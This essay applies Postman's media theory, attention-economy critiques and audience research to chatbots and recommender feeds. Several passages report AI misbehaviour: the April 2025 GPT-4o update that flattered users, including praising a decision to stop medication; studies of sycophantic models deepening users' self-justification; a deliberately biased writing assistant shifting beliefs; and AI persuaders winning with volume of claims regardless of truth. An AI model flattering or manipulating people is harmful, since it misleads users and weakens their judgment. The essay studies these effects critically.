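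It is less clear whether the medium is the language model itself or the chat window. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) notes that the release of ChatGPT led the public to see conversation as the standard form of AI. The same model could instead rank documents or mark errors in a draft. Some traits that seem inherent to language models may therefore come from the chat window, which a company can redesign.

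In the chapter *The Age of Show Business*, Postman asked what television is, what kinds of conversation it permits, what habits of mind it encourages and what sort of culture it produces. He died in 2003, so applying these questions to chatbots means extrapolating from his method.

A chatbot's answer reads smoothly whether or not it is true, which makes hard subjects easier to approach but also makes mistakes harder to notice. The answer is also private, so people can ask what they would be ashamed to ask a teacher, but a class or a family has no common text to argue over. In *Technopoly*, Postman expressed a similar fear that classroom computers would favor private learning over "communal speech".

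Chatbots also tend to be agreeable, which makes it easy to carry on with a plan without meeting a stubborn objection. Their answers have no author in the usual sense, whereas a reader of a signed article can ask who wrote it and what the writer stands to gain. Postman thought computers already discouraged such questions, because people accepted whatever "the computer shows" without asking who had supplied the data and why. He borrowed the term "agentic shift" from the psychologist Stanley Milgram for the way people pass responsibility to something more abstract than themselves. *Neil Postman on AI and education* (Fallon, 2025) is written as the speech Postman might have given about AI. The speech warns schools against gaining efficiency at the expense of intellectual struggle, and holds that AI cannot cultivate judgment.

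One of Postman's objections to television was its information-action ratio, meaning that it gives viewers a lot of information they can do little about. This objection does not carry over to chatbots, because people usually consult a chatbot when they want to do something, such as fix a leaking tap, and they can act on the reply. In one analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, practical guidance accounted for 28.8 percent of use, information seeking for 24.4 percent and writing for 23.9 percent.

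Chatbots also differ from print. Varshney (2025), in *An Annotated Reading of 'The Singer of Tales' in the LLM Era*, compares them with the illiterate Yugoslav bards who composed epic poems as they performed. A chatbot likewise composes a new reply each time, so two people who ask the same question may read different texts. Postman valued print partly because its readers could hold a writer to a fixed set of words.

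### A medium that answers back

Postman also considered ELIZA, a program that, unlike television, could reply to people. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote it in the 1960s, and it imitated a therapist by turning people's statements into questions. Some users refused to believe they were talking to a machine. People confided in ELIZA even if, as Postman insisted, it did not understand its own questions.

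Many young people now turn to AI for companionship and advice. In a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, November 2026). In an 11-country survey by the Christian youth organization Young Life, most of those with an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026).

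In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but the researchers could not tell whether loneliness led them to AI or resulted from using it. About 93 percent of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Almost half of Australians with AI friends rated the relationship highly, compared with 12 percent in Poland. The technology is much the same in both countries, so the difference is hard to explain if a medium alone determines its effects.

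An experiment gives firmer evidence about cause. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The longer break reduced loneliness (coefficient −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after people went back to AI (−0.16, p = 0.02). Those who abstained for longer also met more people face to face. Some said they had asked others for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI.

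This is close to what Postman expected. He suggested in 1998 that the computer would "perhaps" degrade community life, and he cared less about what people did with a technology than that they used it at all. Because 84 percent of participants used AI mainly for productivity, the effect cannot come mostly from simulated friendship. The claim that AI weakens ordinary contact is thus an old claim about computers applied to AI, now with experimental support. That support is modest because both p-values are fairly close to the usual 0.05 cutoff, and people who know they are giving something up may fill the time with friends for that reason alone.

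### Words that people pick up from ChatGPT

Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words unusually often, above all "delve", which makes it possible to check whether the medium changes its users' language. Unscripted speech is better evidence of this than written text, which is a poor source because people may have pasted it from a chatbot.

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) estimated ChatGPT's effect on the words people use in podcasts. A later revision covers 824,634 episodes that a classifier judged spontaneous. They compared each word with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT neither favors nor avoids and that had followed the same trend before its release in November 2022. Their estimate of ChatGPT's effect is the gap that opened between the word and its control after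 the release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44 percent more science and technology episodes than its control predicted (95 percent confidence interval, 22 to 63). The rise was 31 percent in business podcasts and 9 percent in a sample of all categories, while sports podcasts showed a slight fall. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so.

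Use of "delve" then fell. In the latest months it was 15 percent below its control in science and technology and 35 percent below in the general sample. By then the press and social media had made the word notorious as a sign of machine writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) describes how a word can acquire the social meaning "AI-like", which gives speakers a reason to avoid it. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", kept their gains.

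Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each object, the chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the other synonym 23 percent. Only 15 players had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment shows that a chatbot's word choice can cause people to use the same words minutes later, but it did not test effects over years.

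Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) found a weaker result in a smaller test, *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, which compared 22 million words of conversational podcasts from before and after 2022. Words that AI overuses rose moderately as a group, while their synonyms showed no significant change. But only 5 of the 20 words rose significantly on their own, and "delve" was not among them. Six declined, two of them significantly. One of the five was "align", which technology podcast hosts may have said more often because they were discussing AI alignment. Anderson and colleagues leave the cause open, and *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) likewise cautions that detecting such words does not show whether AI has changed human language.

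People have always borrowed words from those they talk to. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) finds that they adapt to a language model about as much as to another person. But one model can talk with hundreds of millions of people, which Yakura and colleagues liken to early broadcasting. That scale amplifies an effect on vocabulary that already existed.

The evidence about "delve" also gives Postman less support than it seems to. Only particular models had a tendency to overuse the word, and a company could remove that tendency with an update, whereas a network could not remove television's reliance on pictures. Borrowing a word also doesn't show that anyone reasons differently.

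### What a testable prediction would need

The claim that chatbots will make people think less well is too vague to test. A testable version would specify one feature of the medium, one ability, and how much that ability should change over what period. For example, one could predict how much a year of reading answers without authors would reduce people's ability to notice when two sources contradict each other.

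Testing the prediction would also require a comparison that keeps the content the same. Researchers could give one group of students a set of facts through a chatbot and another group the same facts in short signed articles. Both groups would then take a test on paper, away from the chatbot, because Postman claimed that television had changed how people behaved even where no set was on, as in courtrooms and churches. If the chatbot group did as well as the other, the prediction would have failed.

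A difference between the groups would still not show that the form of the medium caused it. The researchers would have to repeat the study with several companies' models, including one that cites its sources and gives counterarguments. If the effect appeared with every model, that would support Postman's view. If the effect went away when a model's instructions were changed, the cause would be how companies design their products, and a different owner might be able to remove it after all.

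## How attention is measured, sold and optimized

Companies can easily redesign feeds and chatbots, so their goals matter. Writers on the attention economy try to infer those goals from what the companies sell.

### From scarce attention to a market in behavior

Herbert Simon's 1971 remark about scarce attention concerned organizations, not entertainment. He wanted better filters for busy managers, and argued that a new computer system would help them only if it took in more information than it gave out. A recommender system also filters information, cutting millions of posts down to a few dozen, but Simon assumed that the filter would serve the person reading.

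In 1977 the Canadian economist Dallas Smythe argued that commercial broadcasters sell audiences to advertisers, and that the programs are a "free lunch" to attract those audiences. He called the audiences being sold the "audience commodity", and complained that Marxist critics had studied the messages in the programs and overlooked the sale. He also claimed that viewers do unpaid work for advertisers by learning what to buy. This claim is harder to accept, because viewers can ignore the commercials and advertisers can't fire them for it.

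Michael Goldhaber, a physicist, predicted in 1997 that attention would displace money as the currency of the internet. Instead, people with large followings turned attention into money. He was more perceptive about the "illusory attention" that makes fans feel a star is speaking to them personally, a feeling that chatbots produce more easily than stars do.

In *The Attention Merchants* (2016), the legal scholar Tim Wu traced the business of selling attention to the *New York Sun*. In 1833 the paper sold for a penny, while its rivals cost six cents, and it made its profit from advertising. In Wu's account, the industry intrudes further into people's lives until they revolt, and then it finds another way in. James Williams, who had worked on advertising at Google, focused more on the harm in *Stand Out of Our Light* (2018). He compared digital products to a GPS that keeps taking the driver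 to the wrong place. He thought people could lose their sense of which goals were worth having, as well as their time.

Shoshana Zuboff argued in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that companies collect far more data about behavior than their services need, and sell predictions made from it. Because more reliable predictions are worth more, she thought companies would move from predicting behavior to steering it. The writer Cory Doctorow objected that she had uncritically accepted the industry's boasts about its powers of persuasion. Predicting who will click on an advertisement for shoes is easier than making someone want shoes.

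### How a feed ranks posts

Twitter, now called X, published much of its ranking code in March 2023. Arvind Narayanan explained the central calculation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* When a person opens the feed, the system gathers candidate posts and does the following:

1. A trained model estimates the probability that this person will take each of several actions on a post, such as liking it or replying.
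2. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results.
3. The posts with the highest totals go to the top of the feed.
4. The system records what the person does, and the company uses these records to train the next version of the model.

The score of a post *i* for a user *u* is therefore

score(*u*, *i*) = *w*₁*P*₁(*u*, *i*) + *w*₂*P*₂(*u*, *i*) + … + *w*ₙ*P*ₙ(*u*, *i*)

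where each *P* is the predicted probability of one action and each *w* is its weight. Actions that signal dislike, such as reporting a post, have negative weights.

The 2026 version still uses a weighted sum. According to X, a model based on its chatbot Grok now makes the predictions, and the company has removed "every single hand-engineered feature". *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the code, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the chance that a given viewer will take that action, regardless of how many others already have, so people who concluded that one report cancels 468 likes were mistaken. Reports are so rare that they need a large weight to have any influence.

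A made-up example shows how the formula can go wrong. Ana repairs old bicycles, and the system has two posts to offer her.

| | Repair guide | Insult aimed at cyclists |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's own rating, unknown to the system | 8 out of 10 | 2 out of 10 |
| Chance that she clicks (weight 1) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Chance that she likes it (weight 1) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Chance that she replies (weight 10) | 0.01 | 0.06 |
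| Score | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The insult ranks first. If Ana sends an angry reply, the retrained model may predict a 0.08 chance that she replies to the next insult, raising that insult's score to 1.12. The company could correct this by also predicting whether Ana would say she wanted to see the post. If this prediction has a weight of 2 and the probabilities are 0.8 for the guide and 0.1 for the new insult, the guide would score 2.00 and the insult 1.32. Many platforms already use such survey answers, but they have far fewer of them than clicks.

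Something like Ana's case happened at X, where a few people could change what millions saw by adjusting one number. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, wrote in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X’s algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026) that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of ragebait, meaning posts written to provoke anger. X then gave replies to friends' posts what Bier called a 15x boost, and he said ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. The published code appears to add 15 to the usual weight of 5, making it four times as large.

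### Why a longer session can be a worse one

Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people do, and stated preferences, which are what people say they want. Ranking by engagement relies almost entirely on revealed preferences. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) showed how this can fail even when a company only wants its users to be happy. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has emptied it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

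In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self, and the thoughtful self's judgment counts as the person's real interest. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one automatically. Otherwise the thoughtful self decides whether to stay. Four quantities matter:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the thoughtful self.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the person could be doing.
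- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the thoughtful self still wants another.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

If the person visits at all, the expected number of items viewed, *T*, and the expected net benefit, *S*, are

*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the person wants and the second covers the extra ones viewed on impulse. Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1, *q* is 0.8 and *p* is zero. The person views five items on average and gains 5 units of benefit. The company can double the average session length in two ways. If it finds material that stays worthwhile for longer, raising *q* to 0.9, the benefit doubles to 10. If it finds material that is more moreish, raising *p* to 5/6, the benefit falls to zero. The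 average session is ten items in both cases, so the company can't tell from session length which has happened.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can change only moreishness, *p*, the setting that maximizes engagement leaves the user with no benefit. Any further rise in *p* would make the visit worse than staying away, and the user would quit. But moreish material is sometimes also better, and then engagement and benefit rise together up to a point. A measure that works well for one kind of content may therefore fail for another.

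The model assumes that users know how a typical session will go and stay away if it isn't worth their time. The platform can therefore eliminate the whole benefit of visiting, but it can't leave users worse off on average than if they had never visited. This assumption is optimistic, because real people misjudge their own habits and may find that staying away has become unpleasant because everyone else is on the platform.

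### Users who would pay for the platform to disappear

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested that last possibility with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked for the smallest payment each student would accept to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else carried on. To encourage honest answers, they told students that a randomly drawn offer might be carried out. They then asked what each student would pay, or need to be paid, for all participating students at the university to leave the platform together.

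| Average for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users need to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users need when others are also being asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

These students value TikTok at $55 by the usual economic measure, yet they would pay to be rid of it if their classmates left too. Students who used neither platform also tended to favor a shutdown, which suggests that other people's use leaves those who stay out worse off. *Product market traps in social media*, a summary for policymakers by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports that fear of missing out was the most common reason for continuing among users who wanted a shutdown. Only 5 percent of respondents would have preferred a world without Maps, the comparison app.

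About 60 percent of TikTok users put a negative value on the app's existence at their university, but only 33 percent said they would rather live in a world without it. Among Instagram users, the figures were 46 and 57 percent. Losing an app for four weeks is different from never having had it, and students are unusually sensitive to what their classmates are doing. Still, the experiment undermines a common defense of the attention economy, that people would leave if they were unhappy. Each student may be acting sensibly, without any weakness of will, in staying on an app they would prefer nobody used.

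### Tests on real feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared what Twitter's ranking selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets the ranked feed would have shown each of 806 users and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users rated the tweets without knowing which feed each came from.

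The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the other political side (by 0.24). Users wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more overall (0.06), but wanted the ranked political tweets less than the recent ones (−0.18). The comparison feed came from accounts that users had chosen to follow, so their choice of accounts can't explain the difference.

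When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same tweets by users' stated preferences, anger and partisanship fell, mostly because users had asked for fewer tweets from their political opponents. Hostility toward those opponents stayed about the same. Ranking tweets by what people say they want may therefore make feeds calmer without making them fairer.

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap using values such as tradition, caring and independence. Among 715 American users of X in autumn 2024, posts from accounts they followed matched their own values fairly well (an average correlation of 0.30). The values that the ranking favored had a slight negative correlation with users' own (−0.15), which was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). Likes and reposts matched users' values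 much better than replies did, so the algorithm may be learning the wrong values from angry replies. That explanation rests on only 961 recorded actions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say it still needs a causal test.

It is harder to show that ranking changes what people think. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their political attitudes and hostility toward the other party did not measurably change. In a companion experiment on Facebook, cutting the share of posts from like-minded sources by about a third also left attitudes unchanged.

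These are large, careful experiments, and they count against the idea that a feed strongly influences its readers' politics during an election season. But they could not test every effect that critics fear. Milli and colleagues point out that a ranking system may change what people post, which switching a few thousand users to another feed would not reveal. Meta had also introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so its algorithm may have behaved differently than it ordinarily does.

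Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suggest another reason for the null result. In summer 2023 they paid 4,965 Americans on X to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right on an index of policy and news questions. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. People who switched the other way did not change. The ranked feed had led newcomers to follow conservative activists, and users kept following such accounts after switching it off. An experiment that only turns ranking off can therefore miss an effect that happened earlier.

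Party identification and hostility toward the other party did not change in either direction. The effect comes from about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment and who may differ from the majority who had not. A rightward shift on X doesn't show that ranking by engagement favors the right everywhere.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 X users for a week in summer 2024. The extension used a language model to find posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved them up or down. On a 100-degree scale, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate this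 with about three years of change in American attitudes, though both confidence intervals come close to zero and nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

Time spent, likes and reposts did not change significantly, which is some evidence against the view that platforms need hostility to make money. A company with hundreds of millions of users might still care about a loss too small for this experiment to detect.

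### The same loop in a chatbot

A chatbot can learn from people's reactions without a feed. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them excessively. It praised bad business ideas, and one user reported that it had praised a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's own account closely resembles the ranking loop. Developers train chatbots to produce answers that earn a high reward, a score meant to measure how good an answer is. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it concluded had weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Users in trials liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell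 people what they want to hear, and it released the update. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that people in the trials had also been more likely to come back each day.

ChatGPT carried no advertising at the time, so the pursuit of approval doesn't depend on the sale of audiences to advertisers that Smythe described. The episode also complicates the usual remedy for feeds, which is to optimize for stated preferences, because a thumbs-up is itself a stated preference. People are poor judges of flattery while they are enjoying it, so asking them a month later whether the advice had helped might be a better measure.

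*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained its model on those ratings would make it more flattering.

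Companies can reduce sycophancy when they measure it. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, gave sycophantic replies in under 6 percent of cases in a test designed to provoke them, down from 14.5 percent. But many users missed GPT-4o's warmth, and OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers within days.

### Faster search for what holds people

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to speed up this process because it will more effectively pursue the rewards society already offers for outcomes that are bad for people. They think it could search systematically through works nobody has made yet and find more addictive entertainment, more persuasive conspiracy theories and more absolutist moral ideas. These could displace customs that took centuries to develop.

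The argument requires only a poor measure of what people want, a faster search and people who adapt slowly. The GPT-4o episode shows how a poor measure can do harm. The value of faster search is less certain. If the attention that different versions of a post attract follows a bell curve, the best of ten versions will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a thousand about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9. Each thousandfold increase in the number of versions brings a smaller improvement, unless the system learns from its failures or a few versions attract far more attention than the rest.

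Human reactions are also slow to collect. To detect a rise in the click rate from 10 to 10.1 percent, a company needs to show each version about 1.4 million times. Testing ten thousand versions would take some 14 billion views. AI can write the versions almost for free, but people have limited time to view them. The search for the best version speeds up greatly only if a model can predict reactions well enough to discard most versions before anyone sees them. Ranking systems already predict reactions to existing posts, and applying them to newly generated posts would take little further work.

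A platform that gets better at hooking people may still not keep them for long. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users quit once a platform offers them less than the rest of their lives does, however good its search is. The students Bursztyn and colleagues studied found it harder to leave. Acceleration should therefore do the most harm where it is hard to be the only one who leaves, as on a social network that all one's friends use, and less where people can switch products without losing touch with anyone.

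Resistance can speed up too. Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to rerank feeds with a delay of about three seconds and without X's cooperation, which would have been impractical a few years earlier. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, whereas the revolts in Wu's history took years. But in both of these recent cases, people had noticed a problem and could act on it. A subtler form of flattery might have lasted much longer.

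The acceleration argument amplifies an older one. It relies on the mechanism Williams and Zuboff described, a system that gets better at finding what people respond to, and the target is still human attention. It goes further than Wu with the prediction that harmful techniques will arrive faster than people can learn to resist them. Researchers could check this by repeating Milli and colleagues' audit every year with the same questions. If AI is outpacing people's defenses, the gap between what feeds show them and what they say they want should keep growing, even after they have learned to recognize the previous year's techniques.

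## What audiences do with the culture they are given

Adorno, Postman and the critics of social media mostly studied the firms, media and ranking formulas that supply culture. From the 1940s onward, other researchers studied audiences and found that people talk a message over with friends, misunderstand it, argue with it or ignore it. Scholars call this view the active audience. It matters for AI because people who interpret culture for themselves should be hard to steer, whoever or whatever produces it.

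### Influence that passes through other people

Paul Lazarsfeld, the sociologist who ran the radio project where Adorno had disagreed with his colleagues, led one of the first large studies. During the 1940 presidential campaign, his team interviewed 600 people in Erie County, Ohio, every month from May to November. Only about 8 percent switched between the parties' candidates. Most used the campaign to confirm a choice they already leaned toward, and they mentioned conversations more often than radio or newspapers. Lazarsfeld proposed a "two-step flow", in which opinion leaders who follow a subject closely take ideas from the media and pass them on to friends and relatives.

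Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld developed the idea in *Personal Influence* (1955), which drew on interviews with about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois. They asked what had led each woman to switch grocery brands, change her hairstyle, choose a film or change her opinion on public affairs. Other people often influenced these decisions more than advertisements did. The opinion leaders varied by subject rather than forming a single elite, with women with large families leading on groceries and young single women on fashion and films.

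By 1960 many American researchers held that the media had limited effects and mainly reinforced existing views. The sociologist Todd Gitlin objected in 1978 that this research counted only short-term changes in particular opinions and purchases. A medium that kept everyone's views as they were, or settled which choices people considered, would appear to have no effect in such studies. A woman who resists an advertisement and buys the shampoo her neighbor recommends is still choosing from what shampoo companies decide to sell.

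### Three ways to read a program

Stuart Hall, who directed the Centre for Contemporary Cultural Studies in Birmingham, England, wanted an account that gave weight to both producers and audiences. In a 1973 paper he argued that producers "encode" a meaning in a program and that viewers sometimes "decode" it differently. In a dominant reading, viewers accept the program's framework. In a negotiated reading, they accept it in general but make exceptions for their own situation, like a worker who agrees that the country needs wage restraint but still goes on strike for better pay. In an oppositional reading, they understand the intended meaning but interpret the program within a rival framework, for example by hearing "the national interest" as the interest of employers.

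David Morley tested this scheme on *Nationwide*, the BBC's light early-evening current affairs program. *The Nationwide Television Studies* (Morley and Brunsdon, 1999) reprints the research. Morley showed an ordinary edition from May 1976 to 18 groups and a special on the 1977 budget to 11 others. Most groups had five to ten members who already knew each other from a course. They included apprentices, schoolboys, trainee teachers, bank managers and trade unionists. Morley recorded about half an hour of discussion with each group and began with open questions so that people would use their own words. He lost three of the 29 groups to tape faults.

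The apprentices, schoolboys and managers came closest to dominant readings. Trainee teachers, university students and full-time union officials gave negotiated ones, and a group of shop stewards, the unions' workplace representatives, gave the clearest oppositional reading. Groups of mostly Black students in further education hardly engaged with the program, a response Morley called a "critique of silence". The apprentices, unionists and Black students were all working class, so class alone could not explain why they differed. Morley pointed instead to what class position gives people access to, such as a union, a youth culture or a kind of schooling.

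The bank managers found the budget program patronizing and sensational but said little about its economic assumptions, which they shared. The stewards thought it was quite good entertainment but attacked those assumptions.

Morley had expected that viewers who noticed how a program was steering them would reject its message, but many did not. One apprentice called the presenters "experts at looking average", yet his group accepted the program's account of most items. This gives some support to Adorno's view that people want a deception they can see through. Skepticism about the media does not stop people from accepting its account of events when they have no other.

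The study has clear limits. The groups watched in classrooms instead of at home, some had only two or three members, and Morley classified the readings himself. He also didn't measure opinions beforehand, so his results show how people understood *Nationwide* but not whether it changed their minds.

### *Dallas* abroad and romances at home

*Dallas*, a serial about a Texas oil family, seemed a clear example of the culture industry's output because one American formula drew viewers in dozens of countries. In the 1980s Tamar Liebes and Katz studied how some of these viewers understood it. For each discussion group, a couple invited two other couples they knew to watch an episode and talk about it with a researcher. The study had 50 groups, ten each of Israeli Arabs, recent immigrants to Israel from Russia, Moroccan Jews, kibbutz members and Americans in Los Angeles. The participants were mostly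 lower middle class and had no more than a high school education, so that differences between the groups would more likely reflect culture than schooling.

When Liebes and Katz asked people to retell the episode, Arab and Moroccan groups tended to give the plot in order, as a story about family duty. Russian groups talked about the episode's themes and suspected a hidden message, while Americans and kibbutz members analyzed the characters' personalities. In the episode, Sue Ellen leaves her husband and takes their baby to the home of her former lover and his father. One Arab group agreed that she had gone back to her own father, which made better sense to them.

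In *Interacting With "Dallas"*, Liebes describes viewers using the program as a "forum" for thinking about who they were. Some compared the characters' morals with their own, some tried on unfamiliar roles, and others looked for manipulation or studied the formula. In *Patterns of Involvement in Television Fiction*, Liebes and Katz report that viewers outside the United States seemed more involved than Americans. The groups interpreted the program differently, but they all spent the evening watching it. Japanese viewers resisted more effectively by not watching, and the serial failed there.

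Ien Ang asked readers of a Dutch women's magazine to write to her about *Dallas* and received 42 letters. Many fans found the wealth and plots absurd but the emotions true to life. According to an essay in *Reading into Cultural Studies*, Ang saw their pleasure in the show as a game played with reality rather than an escape from it.

For *Reading the Romance* (1984), Janice Radway surveyed 42 women in a Midwestern town who bought romance novels on the advice of the same bookstore employee. In early interviews they said more about the act of reading than about the stories. Reading gave them time away from the demands of their husbands and children. Radway saw this as a mild protest against a life spent caring for others, but thought it also made that life easier to bear. *Confluent Love and the Evolution of Ideal Intimacy* (2022) repeated the study with readers in 2016 and found that the biggest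 change was in what sexual content meant to them and how much they wanted it. Comparing two dates can't show whether changes in readers' tastes caused changes in the novels or the reverse.

### Interpretation without control

John Fiske, who did much to bring this research to American students, drew the boldest conclusion from it, that television is a "semiotic democracy" in which viewers make their own meanings and pleasures from whatever the industry supplies. His examples included Aboriginal Australian children who reworked television stories about Black characters to fit their view of themselves. He also took the failure of most new records and television series as a sign of the audience's power.

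Critics replied that Fiske had mistaken freedom of interpretation for power. In 1990 the media historian James Curran complained of "old pluralist dishes being reheated", by which he meant that this supposedly radical research had returned to the 1950s theory that media have limited effects. Other critics objected that Fiske had treated an unusual case, the Aboriginal children, as a model of how everyone watches.

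Morley shared many of these doubts, though his own work had inspired much of the research. In *Television, Audiences and Cultural Studies* (1992), he wrote that viewers' power to reinterpret a program is "hardly equivalent" to an institution's power to make it. He quoted Ang's warning against equating "active" with "powerful". He still rejected the idea that audiences are dupes, and he thought critics had to understand why people enjoy commercial culture.

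The objection is sound. The shop stewards who criticized the budget program had no say in the next one. Fiske's point about failures does show that audiences have a veto, since a series that nobody watches will disappear, but a veto only removes options. It is also compatible with Adorno's claim that public approval is part of the system.

### Training a feed and directing a model

Recommender systems respond to what people watch, so audiences can influence the culture they are given as well as interpret it. People can use that influence deliberately only if they know it exists. When Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users for a 2015 paper, more than half did not know that the site filtered their feeds. Some had concluded that friends whose posts never appeared were avoiding them.

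People form informal beliefs about how an algorithm works, which researchers call folk theories, and act on them. Sarah Cen and colleagues (2024) gave 750 people a music player and told them different things about how it learned. Those told that it relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it relied on listening time. People who post also try to evade moderation, for example by writing "unalive" instead of "kill".

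Users who try to train a recommendation system may have only limited influence over it. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation reported an experiment with 22,722 YouTube users who had installed its browser extension. Pressing "dislike" prevented only about 12 percent of unwanted recommendations similar to the rejected video, "not interested" prevented 11 percent, and "don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent. The viewers were active and had a reasonable idea of how the system worked, but YouTube had decided how much each button would affect their recommendations.

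Prompting, or telling a model in words what to make, goes further. Someone who dislikes the end of a story can keep asking for new ones. The old reply to Fiske, that viewers do not decide which programs exist, no longer holds for a work made at one person's request. Another objection, which Morley discusses, still applies. In the 1980s, Graham Murdock pointed out that people with home computers mostly chose among options someone else had designed, and he asked who controlled "the terms on which interaction takes place". The company behind a model still chooses its training, refusals and default style, even though the person prompting it chooses the subject.

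A model can also influence the person instructing it. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favor one side. Its suggestions changed what people wrote and, in a survey afterward, what they said they believed, even though they could reject every suggestion.

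Users have occasionally changed the product itself. The complaints that brought back GPT-4o achieved what no amount of private reinterpretation could have.

### Arguing with a persuasive machine

A chatbot can answer its user's objections, which a television programme cannot do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how much difference that makes. British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

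| Persuader | Average shift, compared with a chat about a neutral topic |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching based on the AI's methods | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 14 points |

The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It sent replies of 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were true. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the other side had made things up.

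In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

These results count against the more hopeful versions of active audience theory, because being able to argue back did not protect participants from persuasion. Of those who began as opponents, 48 percent supported the policy after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. But among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

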